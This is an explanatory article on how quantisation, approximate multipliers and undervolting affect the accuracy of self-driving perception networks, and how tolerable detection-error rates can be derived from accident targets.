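# Performance guarantees for vehicle perception networks on approximate hardware

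## What does a perception network do, and why run it on approximate hardware?

A perception network is the neural network that turns a self-driving vehicle's sensor readings into a list of the road users and obstacles around the vehicle. It runs many times a second on a computer powered by the vehicle, so engineers look for more efficient ways to do its arithmetic. One option is approximate hardware, which allows slightly wrong results in order to use less energy, produce less heat, take up less chip area or run faster. A performance guarantee is a promise about how well the vehicle will still detect pedestrians when some of the arithmetic is inexact.

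### From a camera frame to the brakes

When a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car's front camera records an image. Software corrects and resizes the image and passes it to the network, which returns a list of detections. Each detection describes a supposed object with a box, a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A frame is one sensor reading together with the network's output for it. The reading may be a camera image or a sweep of the lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A tracker then links the new detections to those of earlier frames and keeps an object in memory through short gaps in detection. The planner uses the tracked objects to work out a path and a speed, and a controller turns these into steering and braking commands.

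Most automated vehicles follow a sequence that *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) summarizes as perceive, plan, act. The stages are not always clearly separate. The carmaker Rivian, for instance, trains its driving model end to end.

The automated vehicle described in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) has seven cameras that deliver between 42 and 120 images a second, and a lidar that completes ten sweeps a second with 115,200 points in each. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes a configuration of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in which the later stages run on their own timers, with detection and tracking every 100 milliseconds and control every 30 milliseconds. A 100-millisecond timer gives ten perception updates a second, or 36,000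 in an hour of driving.

On the vehicle with seven cameras, which ran Autoware, the mean delay from perception to driving decision was 522 milliseconds, including 281 in perception and 119 in planning. At 50 km/h, the car travels about seven metres in that time, before the brakes begin to act.

### Missed and false detections

A missed detection, or false negative, is a real object that the network fails to report in a frame. A false detection, or false positive, is a reported object that is not there. According to Oboril and colleagues, after a miss the planner treats an unsafe situation as safe and the vehicle may not slow down enough, whereas a false detection can trigger an unnecessary emergency stop, which endangers anyone following closely. They classify wrong distances and speeds by the same effects, since a car placed too far ahead is in effect a partial miss. Many errors are harmless.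 For example, a phantom car in the next lane, outside the vehicle's path, may not change what the planner does.

To count errors, testers compare the network's boxes with boxes that people have drawn, and accept a detection if the class is right and the two boxes overlap enough. Suppose an image shows five pedestrians and the network returns six boxes. From most to least confident, the boxes are correct, correct, false, correct, correct and false, so the network misses one pedestrian. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, here 4/6 or 67%. Recall is the share of real objects that the network reports, here 4/5 or 80%.

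Both numbers depend on where the engineer sets the confidence threshold. Discarding the two least confident boxes raises precision to 3/4 and lowers recall to 3/5. Average precision doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. To compute its simplest form, one goes through the boxes from most to least confident and records the precision each time a box matches a new pedestrian (1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5). The pedestrian who is never detected counts as zero, and the mean over all five is 0.71. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of the average precisions for all object classes. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the precision-recall curve and how much overlap they require to count a box as correct.

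In *MLPerf Automotive*, Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on synthetic street scenes for an industry benchmark of automotive computers. It also scored 0.71, up from 0.65 before tuning. The score combines misses, false alarms and the ranking of detections by confidence into one number, so it does not give the miss rate. A score of 0.71 therefore does not mean that the detector misses 29% of road users.

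### Multiplying and adding

A neural network consists of layers, and nearly all the work in a layer is multiplying input numbers by stored weights and adding up the products. Engineers call each multiplication and addition a multiply-accumulate. In their 2019 Hot Chips conference presentation on Tesla's driving computer, Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues put multiply-accumulates at 99.7% of all operations in an example image network.

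Even a compact network can need 0.52 billion multiply-accumulates to process an image 224 pixels square, according to Mobileye's *Benchmark Comparison*. An image from an 8-megapixel automotive camera has about 165 times as many pixels. If the work grew roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, each image would need about 86 billion multiply-accumulates. At 30 images a second, one camera would then need about five trillion operations a second, counting multiplications and additions separately.

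Chips do thousands of these steps at once. An accelerator is a part of a chip that holds a large array of multiply-accumulate units, each a small circuit with a multiplier and a running sum. Tesla's 2019 chip has two accelerators, each with a grid of 96 by 96 units, or 9,216. At two billion cycles a second and two operations per unit per cycle, each grid performs 36.8 trillion operations a second, the figure on Tesla's slides. Every unit multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the product to a 30-bit sum. The chip's successor, in cars since February 2023, has three such grids, according to SemiAnalysis' *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion*.

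*Energy-efficient DNN Inference on Approximate Accelerators Through Formal Property Exploration* (Spantidi, Zervakis and colleagues, 2022) points out that the multiplier is the most complex part of the unit and dominates its energy use. This is why researchers want to reduce the energy that multiplication uses.

### Power, heat and delay

A car has less room for extra cooling and machines than a data centre, because it runs on a battery and has people in its cabin. Its computer must also produce results within a fraction of a second.

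Peltonen (2026), in *From Smarter to Hungrier*, estimates that 1,000 watts of computing adds about 5% to an electric car's energy use. Her figures for today's computers, 70 to 150 watts for Tesla's in normal driving and 800 to 1,000 watts for some robotaxi-level features, come from company representatives and industry observers rather than independent measurement. The percentage depends on speed, because a computer's energy use grows with driving time and a motor's mostly with distance. Peltonen assumes 15 to 20 kilowatt-hours per 100 km, so her estimate fits a car at roughly 100 km/h. In city traffic averaging 30 km/h, where robotaxis spend much of their time, the same computer would run for more than three hours over that distance and add closer to 20%.

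All the power the vehicle's computer uses ends up as heat. *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles Part I* (2023) cites a finding that each kilowatt of computing would warm an uncooled cabin by up to 10 °C a minute, so the vehicle must also use energy for cooling. Tesla's engineers set a limit of 100 watts for the whole computer and 40 watts for each chip.

Delay is the tightest of the three limits. *SWIFT* (2026) tested its effect on a simulated car by making the car carry out each command only after a set delay. At 100 milliseconds, the car had a driving score of 75.6 and completed 52% of its routes successfully. The score fell to 50.2 at 500 milliseconds and to 11.3 at one second, when the car completed fewer than 1% of its routes successfully. The car waited for each command to take effect before it began the next decision, so the drop reflects fewer decisions as well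 as later commands.

Rare slow frames matter as well as the average delay. Shojaei and colleagues therefore rate computers by the delay that 99.9% of queries stay within. One frame in a thousand is still slower, or about one every 33 seconds at 30 frames a second. On a data-centre graphics processor, their detector's 99.9% delay was 592 milliseconds for a single 8-megapixel image.

Approximate arithmetic can ease all three limits, but only partly. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) warns that sensors that draw a lot of power can dominate the energy budget even when the network is efficient. In Peltonen's laboratory set-up, the lidar drew 42 watts and the computer 35, although the computer was only reading and saving data, not running a network. Delay also has sources other than arithmetic. On the Autoware vehicle, a faster way of passing data between programs on the same computer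 cut an estimated 232 of the 522 milliseconds. Improving the multipliers would not have removed that delay.

### What is in cars and what is still research

*Approximate Computing Survey, Part II* (Leon, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) covers many approximation techniques, three of which matter most for perception. Quantisation stores and computes the network's numbers with fewer bits, typically as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers, which introduces rounding errors. An approximate multiplier is a simplified circuit that returns slightly wrong products for some inputs. Undervolting runs a circuit below its safe supply voltage, which saves energy but causes occasional errors when a signal arrives too late.

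The makers' own documents indicate that quantisation to 8 bits is ordinary practice. Tesla's units have multiplied 8-bit numbers since 2019. Mobileye's *EyeQ* page rates the EyeQ6 Lite, a chip for front cameras, at 5 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the larger EyeQ6 High at 34 trillion. NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits* page gives 254 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second for the Orin chip and 1,000 trillion for its successor, Thor. Rivian claims 1,600 trillion for its third-generation computer, but this is a "sparse" figure, which counts multiplications by zero that the chip can skip.

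The number of bits used for each value is still falling. NVIDIA (2025) advertises that Thor processes 4-bit floating-point numbers at twice the 8-bit rate and supports training networks to tolerate them. The Thor developer kit draws 350 watts, so a more efficient format does not by itself keep power use low. Makers seem to use much of the saving to run larger networks.

None of these documents mentions approximate multipliers or undervolting. The omission is weak evidence, since product pages don't show the full circuit design, but it is consistent with the survey by Leon and colleagues, whose industrial examples (Google, IBM and Samsung) rely on reduced precision and on skipping computations. Tesla's slides say the chip supports dynamic voltage and frequency scaling, which could be mistaken for undervolting. In its ordinary form, that technique lowers the voltage and the clock speed together,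 so that every signal still arrives in time and the results stay exact, whereas undervolting gives up that timing margin.

The difference in maturity affects how to interpret a reported loss. Researchers measure the loss from an approximation against an exact baseline, which is the same network without that approximation. Spantidi and colleagues, for example, test approximate multipliers on a network that already runs in 8 bits, so a 1% loss in such a study comes on top of any loss from quantisation.

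### Four meanings of "guarantee"

A guarantee about a perception network may mean a measured score, a statistical bound, a mathematical proof or an accepted safety case. Whoever gives the guarantee commits to something very different in each case.

A measured score is a result on a particular test set. Shojaei and colleagues accept a quantised version of their 3D detection network only if it keeps 99% of the accuracy of the 32-bit original, and they require 99.9% for their simpler networks. They chose 99% because published versions of the 3D network in mixed 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic had fallen short of 99.9% but stayed above 99%. They wanted to balance safety against feasibility, but the threshold mostly reflects what quantisation can achieve today, not a calculation of how many missed detections are tolerable on the road. Stating a limit formally does not necessarily make it more than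 a test-set result. Spantidi and colleagues write their limits on accuracy loss as temporal-logic formulas and describe these as "guaranteed to be satisfied", but they check the formulas against accuracy on test images.

A statistical bound puts an upper limit on the probability of failure beyond the observed data, under stated assumptions. Yano and Azumi give an example from timing. The running time of driving software varies so much with the scene that a single worst-case figure is too pessimistic to be useful, so engineers instead bound the probability that a program runs longer than a given time. They can then match that probability to the failure rate that the safety goal allows. Some failures will still occur, so Yano and Azumi want a backup emergency stop that is certain to execute. The bound is also only as reliable as the assumption that future driving conditions will resemble those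 in which the data were collected.

A mathematical proof covers every input in a stated set. In the Tesla unit, for example, the product of two 8-bit numbers fits into 16 bits, and the running sum has 30 bits. The 14 spare bits leave room to add 2¹⁴ = 16,384 products, so no image can make a sum of that length overflow. This proof doesn't show that the network will detect a pedestrian behind a van. Proofs about detection are much harder to obtain, partly because they would have to start from a formula for "pedestrian", which nobody can write down.

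A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In practice, it becomes a guarantee once the people responsible accept it. Oboril and colleagues write that before mass deployment, manufacturers of automated vehicles have to justify to the authorities that their vehicles drive more safely than people do. The evidence can include scores, bounds and proofs, as well as features outside the network, such as the second chip and second power supply in Tesla's computer. Certificates for components support only part of the argument. NVIDIA describes the operating system for its chips as certifiable under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, but a detector running on it can still miss a pedestrian, and the manufacturer has to argue separately that this will happen rarely enough.

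## What errors does approximate hardware introduce?

Errors from quantisation, approximate multipliers and undervolting differ in size and predictability. Quantisation shifts every value slightly by rounding it, whereas undervolting can delay a signal and change a single result by millions.

### Rounding to 8 bits

To store a number x in 8 bits, software divides it by a scale s, rounds the result to a whole number and adds a fixed offset z, the zero point:

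q = round(x / s) + z

If q falls outside the 8-bit range, the software clips it to the nearest end. The stored integer represents the value s × (q − z). Weights tend to cluster around zero, so engineers often set z to 0 and restrict q to between −127 and 127.

Suppose a layer has the four weights 0.635, −0.212, 0.048 and 0.003. The scale is chosen so that the largest weight becomes 127, which makes it 0.635 / 127 = 0.005. Rounding then changes each weight by at most half a step, or 0.0025. If the layer also had a fifth weight of 12.7, the scale would grow to 12.7 / 127 = 0.1, and the other four weights would round to 0.6, −0.2, 0 and 0.

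| Original weight | Integer at s = 0.005 | Value it stands for | Integer at s = 0.1 | Value it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.635 | 127 | 0.635 | 6 | 0.6 |
| −0.212 | −42 | −0.210 | −2 | −0.2 |
| 0.048 | 10 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.003 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |

Engineers can limit an outlier's effect by giving each channel of a layer its own scale, so that the outlier reduces precision only in its own channel. They can also clip the outlier, which creates a large error in that value but keeps the errors in the others small.

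Activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, are harder to quantise because they depend on the image. *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (2025) distinguishes between static and dynamic quantisation. In static quantisation, engineers fix the range beforehand by running sample images through the network, a step called calibration. In dynamic quantisation, the computer calculates the range for each new input, which takes extra time. A static range fits only images that resemble the samples. If low sun or oncoming headlights push the activations beyond that range, the hardware clips them.

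The calibration method can affect accuracy more than the number of bits does. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) describes a detector that finds people from the air. Its average precision was 0.702 in floating point and 0.694 in 8 bits when the range was set from the smallest and largest values in the samples. With the software library's default method, a moving average, the same weights had an average precision of 0.361.

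One badly chosen scale can disable a detector. In *CucumberVision at the Edge*, Kaur, Singh and colleagues (2026) quantised a network that detects cucumbers in a greenhouse. Its last layer puts box coordinates (0 to 640 pixels) and confidence scores (0 to 1) into one block of numbers with a single scale. The coordinates forced a step of 7.71 between representable values. A confidence of 0.85 is about a ninth of that step, so it rounded to zero, and the network detected no cucumbers in any image.

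Better calibration could not have helped, because covering 640 pixels with 255 steps requires a step of at least 2.5, and a score of 0.85 rounds to zero unless the step is below 1.7. Leaving the last layer in floating point restored the detections but reduced the speed-up from 2.43 to 1.37 times. Newer detectors that output their final list of boxes directly typically use the same layout, so the problem is not confined to greenhouses.

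### Losses on driving images

Partial losses in detection are easier to overlook than a detector that reports nothing. Karjol and Hanna (2026), in *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, measured such losses on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images. They trained two detectors, YOLOv8-L (43.7 million parameters) and YOLOv8-S (11.2 million), on 70,000 of the images. They then converted both to 8 bits without retraining (post-training quantisation), using 1,024 images for calibration. They scored the detectors by mAP50, which is mAP with a required overlap of at least 50%.

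| | YOLOv8-L | YOLOv8-S |
|---|---|---|
| mAP50, full precision | 0.595 | 0.533 |
| mAP50, 8 bits | 0.456 | 0.502 |
| Recall, full precision | 0.554 | 0.480 |
| Recall, 8 bits | 0.416 | 0.421 |

After quantisation, the larger detector lost 23% of its mAP50 and the smaller one lost 6%. This left the smaller detector with the higher score, so a team that chose between them by full-precision score would have deployed the worse one.

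The smaller detector's recall fell by 12%, twice the relative drop in its mAP50. Out of 100 labelled objects, it missed roughly 58 instead of 52, while the larger detector missed 58 instead of 45. A lower confidence threshold might recover some of these objects, but with more false detections.

It is not clear why the larger detector did so badly. Karjol and Hanna attribute the loss to a wider spread of weights in large networks, but they take this explanation from earlier work and do not test it. An unsuitable calibration method could also be responsible, since the choice of method mattered so much for the aerial detector. Losses also vary between network designs. In the image-classification tests of *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026), conversion to 8 bits lowered accuracy by about 6 points for two designs and by only 1 or 2 points for two others.

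Other driving networks have fared much better than YOLOv8-L, including BEVFormer and UniAD, the two behind the 99% threshold of Shojaei and colleagues. Both ran partly in 16 bits, which may explain the difference, because rounding harms some layers much more than others. Anderson, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking*, tested this on a network that tracks people and robots with fixed warehouse cameras. With the image-processing layers in 8 bits, the overall tracking score rose slightly, from 47.0 to 47.8. When they also quantised the attention layers, which combine information from different places and times, the score dropped to 35.2.

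Even with the higher-scoring setting, the average time for which the system tracked a person without a break fell from 60.0 to 12.3 seconds. The overall score did not reflect this drop. However, the test covered only 100 seconds of synthetic video, and the measure is noisy, since other 8-bit settings gave anything from 5.7 to 75.0 seconds.

### Which road users does quantisation affect most?

Karjol and Hanna give separate scores for pedestrians (0.685 for the larger detector), cyclists (0.522) and motorcyclists (0.503) only at full precision, so their BDD100K study does not show which errors approximate hardware introduces. They leave a breakdown by size, lighting and weather to future work.

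There is little evidence from other settings. *MCAQ-YOLO* (2025) scores small, medium and large objects separately, but its images show construction sites and everyday scenes. In *Moving Like a Human*, the 8-bit detector found 80% of people who were 32 to 72 pixels tall, 73% of those between 20 and 32 pixels, and 59% of those between 12 and 20. Because these figures cover only the 8-bit version, they show that people who appear smaller are harder to detect, but not how much of the difficulty comes from quantisation. Rounding plausibly does most harm to the detection of distant pedestrians, whose signal is already weak, but a manufacturer would have to measure this on its own network.

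### Retraining with rounding

Engineers can also let the network adapt to the rounding. *Real-Time Multi-Object Tracking using YOLOv8 and SORT on a SoC FPGA* (2025) describes quantisation-aware training, in which the training program stores the weights at full precision but rounds the weights and each layer's inputs whenever it processes an image. It then adjusts the stored weights to reduce the errors that remain. This usually gives better accuracy than rounding a network after training.

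Retraining does not recover all the lost accuracy, at least below 8 bits. *Task-Specific Zero-shot Quantization-Aware Training for Object Detection* (2025) reports that, with an established retraining method, a small YOLOv5 detector still lost 5.1% of mAP at 6 bits and a large one lost 5.6%. In *Zero-Shot Quantization for Object Detectors using Off-the-Shelf Generative Models* (2026), detectors retrained on 2,000 images reached an mAP of 35.0 at 8 bits but only 21.0 at 4 bits. Both studies used everyday photographs. Networks running at 4 bits on car chips such as Thor may also lose accuracy, although Thor's 4-bit floating-point format has finer steps near zero.

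Karjol and Hanna tested knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a large one, but not quantisation-aware training. The distilled YOLOv8-S lost almost exactly as much mAP50 as the ordinary one (from 0.532 to 0.502). Its 8-bit recall was practically the same, but its 8-bit precision was higher, at 0.748 against 0.653. Distillation therefore reduced false detections but not missed ones, which is weak support for their conclusion that safety-critical detectors require it.

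### Multipliers that skip part of the work

Binary multiplication works like long multiplication on paper. To compute W × A, the circuit shifts a copy of W to the position of each 1 bit in A, then adds the copies, which are called partial products. Two 8-bit numbers give eight partial products of eight bits each, with all zeros for each 0 bit in A, and most of the circuit is used to add them. Leaving out some of these 64 bits makes the circuit smaller and saves power.

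*Leveraging Highly Approximated Multipliers in DNN Inference* (Zervakis, Frustaci and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of doing this. The table shows the paper's most aggressive setting of each, applied to 100 × 45, whose exact product is 4,500. "A mod 8" means the remainder after dividing A by 8.

| Design | What the circuit leaves out | Amount missing from the product | 100 × 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
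| Perforated | The three lowest rows | W × (A mod 8) | 4,000 |
| Truncated | The seven lowest columns | The sum of the bits in those columns | 4,352 |
| Recursive | The product of the two lower 4-bit halves | (W mod 16) × (A mod 16) | 4,448 |

The error depends on the inputs. The perforated multiplier computes 100 × 40 exactly, but its result for 100 × 45 is 500 too low because 45 mod 8 is 5.

*Libraries of Approximate Circuits* (Mrazek, Sekanina and Vasicek, 2020) lists the usual error measures for approximate circuits. The error rate is the share of input pairs that give a wrong result, the mean error is the average size of the error, and the worst-case error is the largest error for any pair. Over all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit inputs, the perforated multiplier has a mean error of about 446 and a worst-case error of 255 × 7 = 1,785.

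For 8-bit circuits, a computer can test every pair of inputs. A 16-bit multiplier has more than four billion pairs, so engineers either test a sample or use a logic solver to prove that the error never exceeds a given limit. Such a proof covers only one multiplier, and it is harder to determine how far it limits the error in the network's output. Mrazek and colleagues also mention that a multiplier for neural networks has to return exactly zero when one input is zero. An average error can hide violations of this condition, and networks contain so many zeros that even a small mistake there would add up quickly.

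### Errors that add up and errors that cancel

A neuron adds up hundreds of products, so it matters whether their errors have the same sign. All three designs in the table are biased toward results that are too low. Zervakis and colleagues show that when k products are summed, the mean error is k times that of a single product, while the standard deviation of the error is only √k times as large if the errors are independent.

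Suppose a neuron adds 576 products (a window of 3 by 3 positions across 64 channels) and all input values are equally likely. With the perforated multiplier, the sum is too low by about 576 × 446 ≈ 257,000 on average, or just under 3%. The standard deviation of the error is 425 for one product and √576 × 425 ≈ 10,200 for the sum. A balanced multiplier, whose errors average zero, would remove the 257,000 offset but keep the same spread if its standard deviation per product were also 425. In real images, neighbouring values resemble each other, so the errors probably cancel less well than this calculation assumes.

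*A Reconfigurable Multiplier Architecture for Error-Resilient Applications in RISC-V Core* (Jaswal, Krishna and Srinivasu, 2026) describes two approximate multipliers. The first multiplier's basic adding block is wrong for 8 of 32 input combinations, each time too high by 1. The second multiplier's block is wrong for 13, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The first multiplier gets up to 67% of products wrong, with a mean relative error of up to 7.7%. The second gets up to 76% wrong, but its mean relative error stays below 6% because its errors partly cancel.

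Both multipliers have one exact mode and 255 levels of approximation, which software can change while the processor runs. A mild mode approximates only the low columns of the product. An aggressive mode also approximates higher columns, and the error jumps with each more significant column it includes. Designers can therefore assign exact, mild or aggressive modes to different parts of a network, subject to a limit on accuracy loss.

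At their most approximate settings, the two designs use 23% and 28% less energy than a conventional exact multiplier. In exact mode, however, their flexibility makes them use more energy than the conventional circuit, about 4% more for the first design and 31% more for the second. An accelerator that had to stay in exact mode most of the time would waste energy with the second design.

### Correcting the error at run time

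Zervakis and colleagues reduce the error while the network runs, without retraining it. They use a control variate, a quantity that is easy to compute and closely follows the error. In the perforated design, each product omits the weight times the remainder of its activation, so the sum is missing the total of these amounts. The circuit estimates that total by adding up the remainders and multiplying once by the average weight, then adds the result back to the sum. Computing the total exactly would cancel the energy saving.

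Suppose the weights are 100, 110 and 90 and the remainders are 5, 3 and 6. The multiplier drops 500 + 330 + 540 = 1,370. The correction adds back the average weight times the sum of the remainders, 100 × (5 + 3 + 6) = 1,400, so the final error is 30. The correction removes the bias, and the remaining error is small if the weights are close to their average.

The test covered six networks that classify the tiny images in the CIFAR datasets. Dropping two rows cut power by about 36%, with an average accuracy loss of 0.85%. Dropping three rows cut power by 46%, with an accuracy loss of 6%, and accuracy would have been another 21% lower without the correction. The abstract's combination of 45% less power and under 1% accuracy loss does not match these averages.

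The formula also shows that a multiplier that drops three rows loses the pattern within an image patch if every activation there is below 8. The multiplier returns zero for all of these activations, and the correction restores only their sum times the average weight, which is the same for every patch with that sum. A dark figure against a dark road could produce such weak activations, and average accuracy on CIFAR is weak evidence of how well the network handles that case.

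### Late signals at low voltage

Lowering a chip's supply voltage, called undervolting, reduces power roughly with the square of the voltage. It also makes transistors switch more slowly, so a signal may not arrive within the fixed time the clock allows. The circuit then stores whatever value is on the wire when the clock ticks, even if that value is wrong.

Timing errors affect the high bits most because those bits often depend on a carry from the lower ones. Adding 1 to 127 turns 0111 1111 into 1000 0000, and the carry has to pass through seven positions before the top bit changes. If the clock ticks just before the carry arrives, the circuit stores 0000 0000, which is 0 instead of 128. In a 24-bit sum, an error in the top bit can change the result by more than eight million.

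*GAVINA* (Fornt, Fontova-Musté and colleagues, 2025) describes an accelerator that protects the important bits. It processes numbers one bit position at a time, so it can choose a voltage for each position. The important positions run at 0.55 volts, which is high enough for all signals to arrive in time, and the others run at 0.35 volts. In the most aggressive setting, the power of the undervolted part falls by a factor of 3.5. The efficiency of the whole accelerator improves by a factor of only 1.96, because the memories keep drawing power.

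The gain shrinks to 20% if the loss of accuracy must be negligible. On the same accelerator, going from 8 bits to 2 without undervolting improves efficiency about thirteenfold, though it also reduces accuracy. This may help explain why chipmakers have reduced the number of bits first.

The GAVINA figures come from simulations of the finished circuit layout, not from a manufactured chip, and the test network was ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Simulating the circuit takes about two hours per image, so Fornt and colleagues built a faster model that randomly flips bits at the frequencies observed in the detailed simulation. The chance of an error depends on the bit's position, the correct result, the previous result and whether neighbouring bits are wrong. The model treats all computing units as alike.

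Real units differ because no two transistors are manufactured exactly alike. *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization* (Maras, Chaidos et al., 2026) simulates a 2-nanometre accelerator at 0.5 volts instead of the usual 0.7, with and without this variation. Nearly all errors fell in the top seven bits of the 24-bit sums when there was no variation, but they reached down to the 12th bit when the variation was unfavourable. Errors in one of the 1,024 multiply-accumulate units were enough to reduce the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to 0%. Using 4-bit inputs did not make errors rarer, because the same long carry chains still had to switch.

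To prevent these errors, the training program keeps sums small enough to fit in the reliable bits, and the hardware masks the rest. At 0.5 volts, all 24 bits are reliable at a clock speed of 1 GHz, 19 at 1.4 GHz, 14 at 1.8 GHz and 11 at 2 GHz. With N-bit inputs, P reliable bits and weights that average zero, a sum cannot overflow if the absolute values of its integer weights add up to at most (2ᴾ − 2) / (2ᴺ − 1).

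With 14 safe bits and 8-bit inputs, the weights of a neuron can add up to at most 64, so most of the 576 weights in the earlier example would have to be zero. With 4-bit inputs, the limit rises to 1,092. Maras and colleagues therefore use fewer bits, set many weights to zero and slow the clock for layers that need larger sums.

Across four networks, the method used 39% less energy on average than running at 0.7 volts, and the three image networks lost less than 1% accuracy. Part of the saving comes from the lower voltage. Compared with a chip that runs at 0.5 volts and slowly enough to avoid all errors, the method saved 18% to 20% of the energy on two convolutional networks and 12% to 14% on two transformers. The arithmetic in the safe bits is exact, but only if the engineers have identified those bits correctly for the particular chip.

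### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Quantisation and approximate multipliers make the same error every time they receive the same input. An engineer who finds a missed pedestrian in a recording can therefore replay the frame, trace the cause and check that a change fixes it. Test results apply to every car with the same hardware and software, but all these cars would also miss the same pedestrian, as would a backup computer running the same network. Errors can also persist from frame to frame, since consecutive frames are often nearly identical.

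Results are repeatable only when the hardware and software both stay the same. Kaur and colleagues ran their cucumber detector without quantisation on a laptop and on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. The detector drew almost identical boxes on both machines, but its outlines of the cucumbers overlapped by only 82% on average and 45% in the worst case. A manufacturer that moves a network to a new chip should therefore repeat its tests, even if the weights stay the same.

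Undervolting errors vary more. In Maras and colleagues' simulations, the location of the failing unit differs from chip to chip. In Fornt and colleagues' simulations, the same calculation can be right or wrong depending on the one before it. Temperature and ageing also change how fast transistors switch, but neither study measures their effect. An error that occurs in a hot car may therefore not reappear on a test bench or on another car's chip.

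These errors are partly systematic, however. Maras and colleagues expect a slow carry chain to fail persistently, because an accelerator uses the same paths over and over. One car could therefore have a lasting defect that no other car in the fleet shares, whereas bit flips caused by radiation are random and can happen in exact hardware too. To rule out such a defect, the manufacturer would have to either measure every chip repeatedly as it ages or keep the voltage high enough for the slowest chip. The higher voltage would lose some of the energy savings from undervolting.

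## How reliable must a vehicle's perception be?

A manufacturer can work out how many perception errors a vehicle may make from an acceptable accident rate. Oboril and colleagues at Intel and Mobileye did this for motorway driving. They calculated that a limit of one severe accident per million hours allows about one dangerous miss per 200,000 hours. The detector they tested made about twelve dangerous misses per hour.

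### Errors that can cause a crash

Many perception errors have no consequences, so the calculation should count only those that could lead to a crash. Oboril and colleagues call an error safety-relevant if it changes the planner's safety decision, so that the vehicle either brakes hard for no reason or fails to brake when it should. A safety-relevant error is severe if the resulting collision could cause serious or fatal injuries. As a first approximation, they assume this is possible when the two vehicles' speeds differ by more than 30 km/h.

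One test of whether a perception error is safety-relevant compares the real distance to the vehicle ahead, the distance that the perception system reports, and the minimum safe distance. The minimum comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe driving. Suppose the minimum is 60 metres and the real distance is 45. If the system reports 70 metres, the error counts as safety-relevant because the planner has no input telling it to slow down. If the system reports 55 metres, the 10-metre error doesn't count because the reported distance is also below the minimum. An undetected vehicle has a reported distance of infinity.

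It also matters which vehicle the system misses. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) simulated a car crossing a one-way street through gaps in the traffic and corrupted the list of vehicles passed from perception to control. Hiding a vehicle raised the odds of a collision 5.2 times on average. Hiding or duplicating the first vehicle in the row raised the odds about sixfold, whereas doing the same to the third vehicle cut them to a quarter of normal. A benchmark would have counted all these errors equally. The exact numbers depend on the layout of this one intersection.

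### From an accident target to an error rate

A severe perception error leads to a crash only if it happens in a dangerous situation, such as close behind a braking car. Oboril and colleagues therefore multiply two quantities:

vehicle failure rate = perception error rate × probability of a dangerous situation

The full model sums this product over missed and false detections, road types and speeds. For the motorway, it includes only misses. According to the paper's calculation, a false alarm at 130 km/h causes a severe collision only if the car brakes hard for a full second while another vehicle follows less than 20 metres behind.

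The estimated probability of a dangerous situation comes from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorway traffic. A situation counts as dangerous if the vehicle ahead is braking, or if the car is approaching a slower vehicle and could hit it within five seconds.

| Speed range | Share of driving time | Probability of a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
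| 100–130 km/h | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 km/h | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| All speeds | 1.000 | | 0.199 |

A car on the motorway is therefore in a dangerous situation about 20% of the time (a probability of 0.199). The paper also gives the overall probability as 0.176, but that is the value for the middle speed range, and the paper's derived error rates match 0.199.

The accident target is based on the accident rate of human drivers. Oboril and colleagues count 19,980 severe accidents over 252.8 billion kilometres driven on German motorways in 2019. At an average of 100 km/h, that distance takes 2.5 billion hours, so there was one severe accident in about 130,000 hours. The count seems high for severe accidents alone and may include some that caused only slight injuries. If so, human drivers are safer than this baseline suggests, and the target for machines should be stricter.

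Oboril and colleagues want automated vehicles to be 10 to 100 times better than human drivers. They round these targets to one failure per million hours and one per ten million hours. Dividing one failure per million hours by 0.199 gives a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour, or one in 200,000 hours. Matching human drivers would allow one severe miss in about 25,000 hours.

This limit covers misses from every source, including random hardware faults and poor training, so an approximation can use up only part of it. If a manufacturer reserved a tenth of the limit for the approximation, rounding or timing errors could add at most one severe miss in two million hours.

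### A detector that fails every 25 minutes

Oboril and colleagues tested PointPillars, a network that finds objects in lidar data, to show how far a real detector is from the limit. They ran it on 25,200 frames from a public Lyft dataset, equivalent to 1.4 hours of driving. It had three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total. They count every missed frame as an error, so the rate is 17 / 1.4 = 12.1 errors per hour (the paper misprints the unit as "errors/second"). Multiplying this by the probability of a dangerous situation gives one vehicle failure about every 0.4 hours. Severe misses would have to be 2.4 million times rarer to meet the limit.

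This detector serves to illustrate the method, and a real vehicle with several cameras, lidars and radars is expected to do much better. No sufficiently large public dataset for motorway perception existed, so the misses come from Lyft's recordings and the traffic situations from highD, and the two don't quite match. Because the Lyft data lacked detailed speeds, the analysis assumes that every missed vehicle was standing still and that the car was driving at the speed limit, which makes the result pessimistic. The highD recordings show human drivers, whereas an automated car may keep larger gaps and get into fewer dangerous situations. Even the distribution of speeds in highD still shifted noticeably with each added recording.

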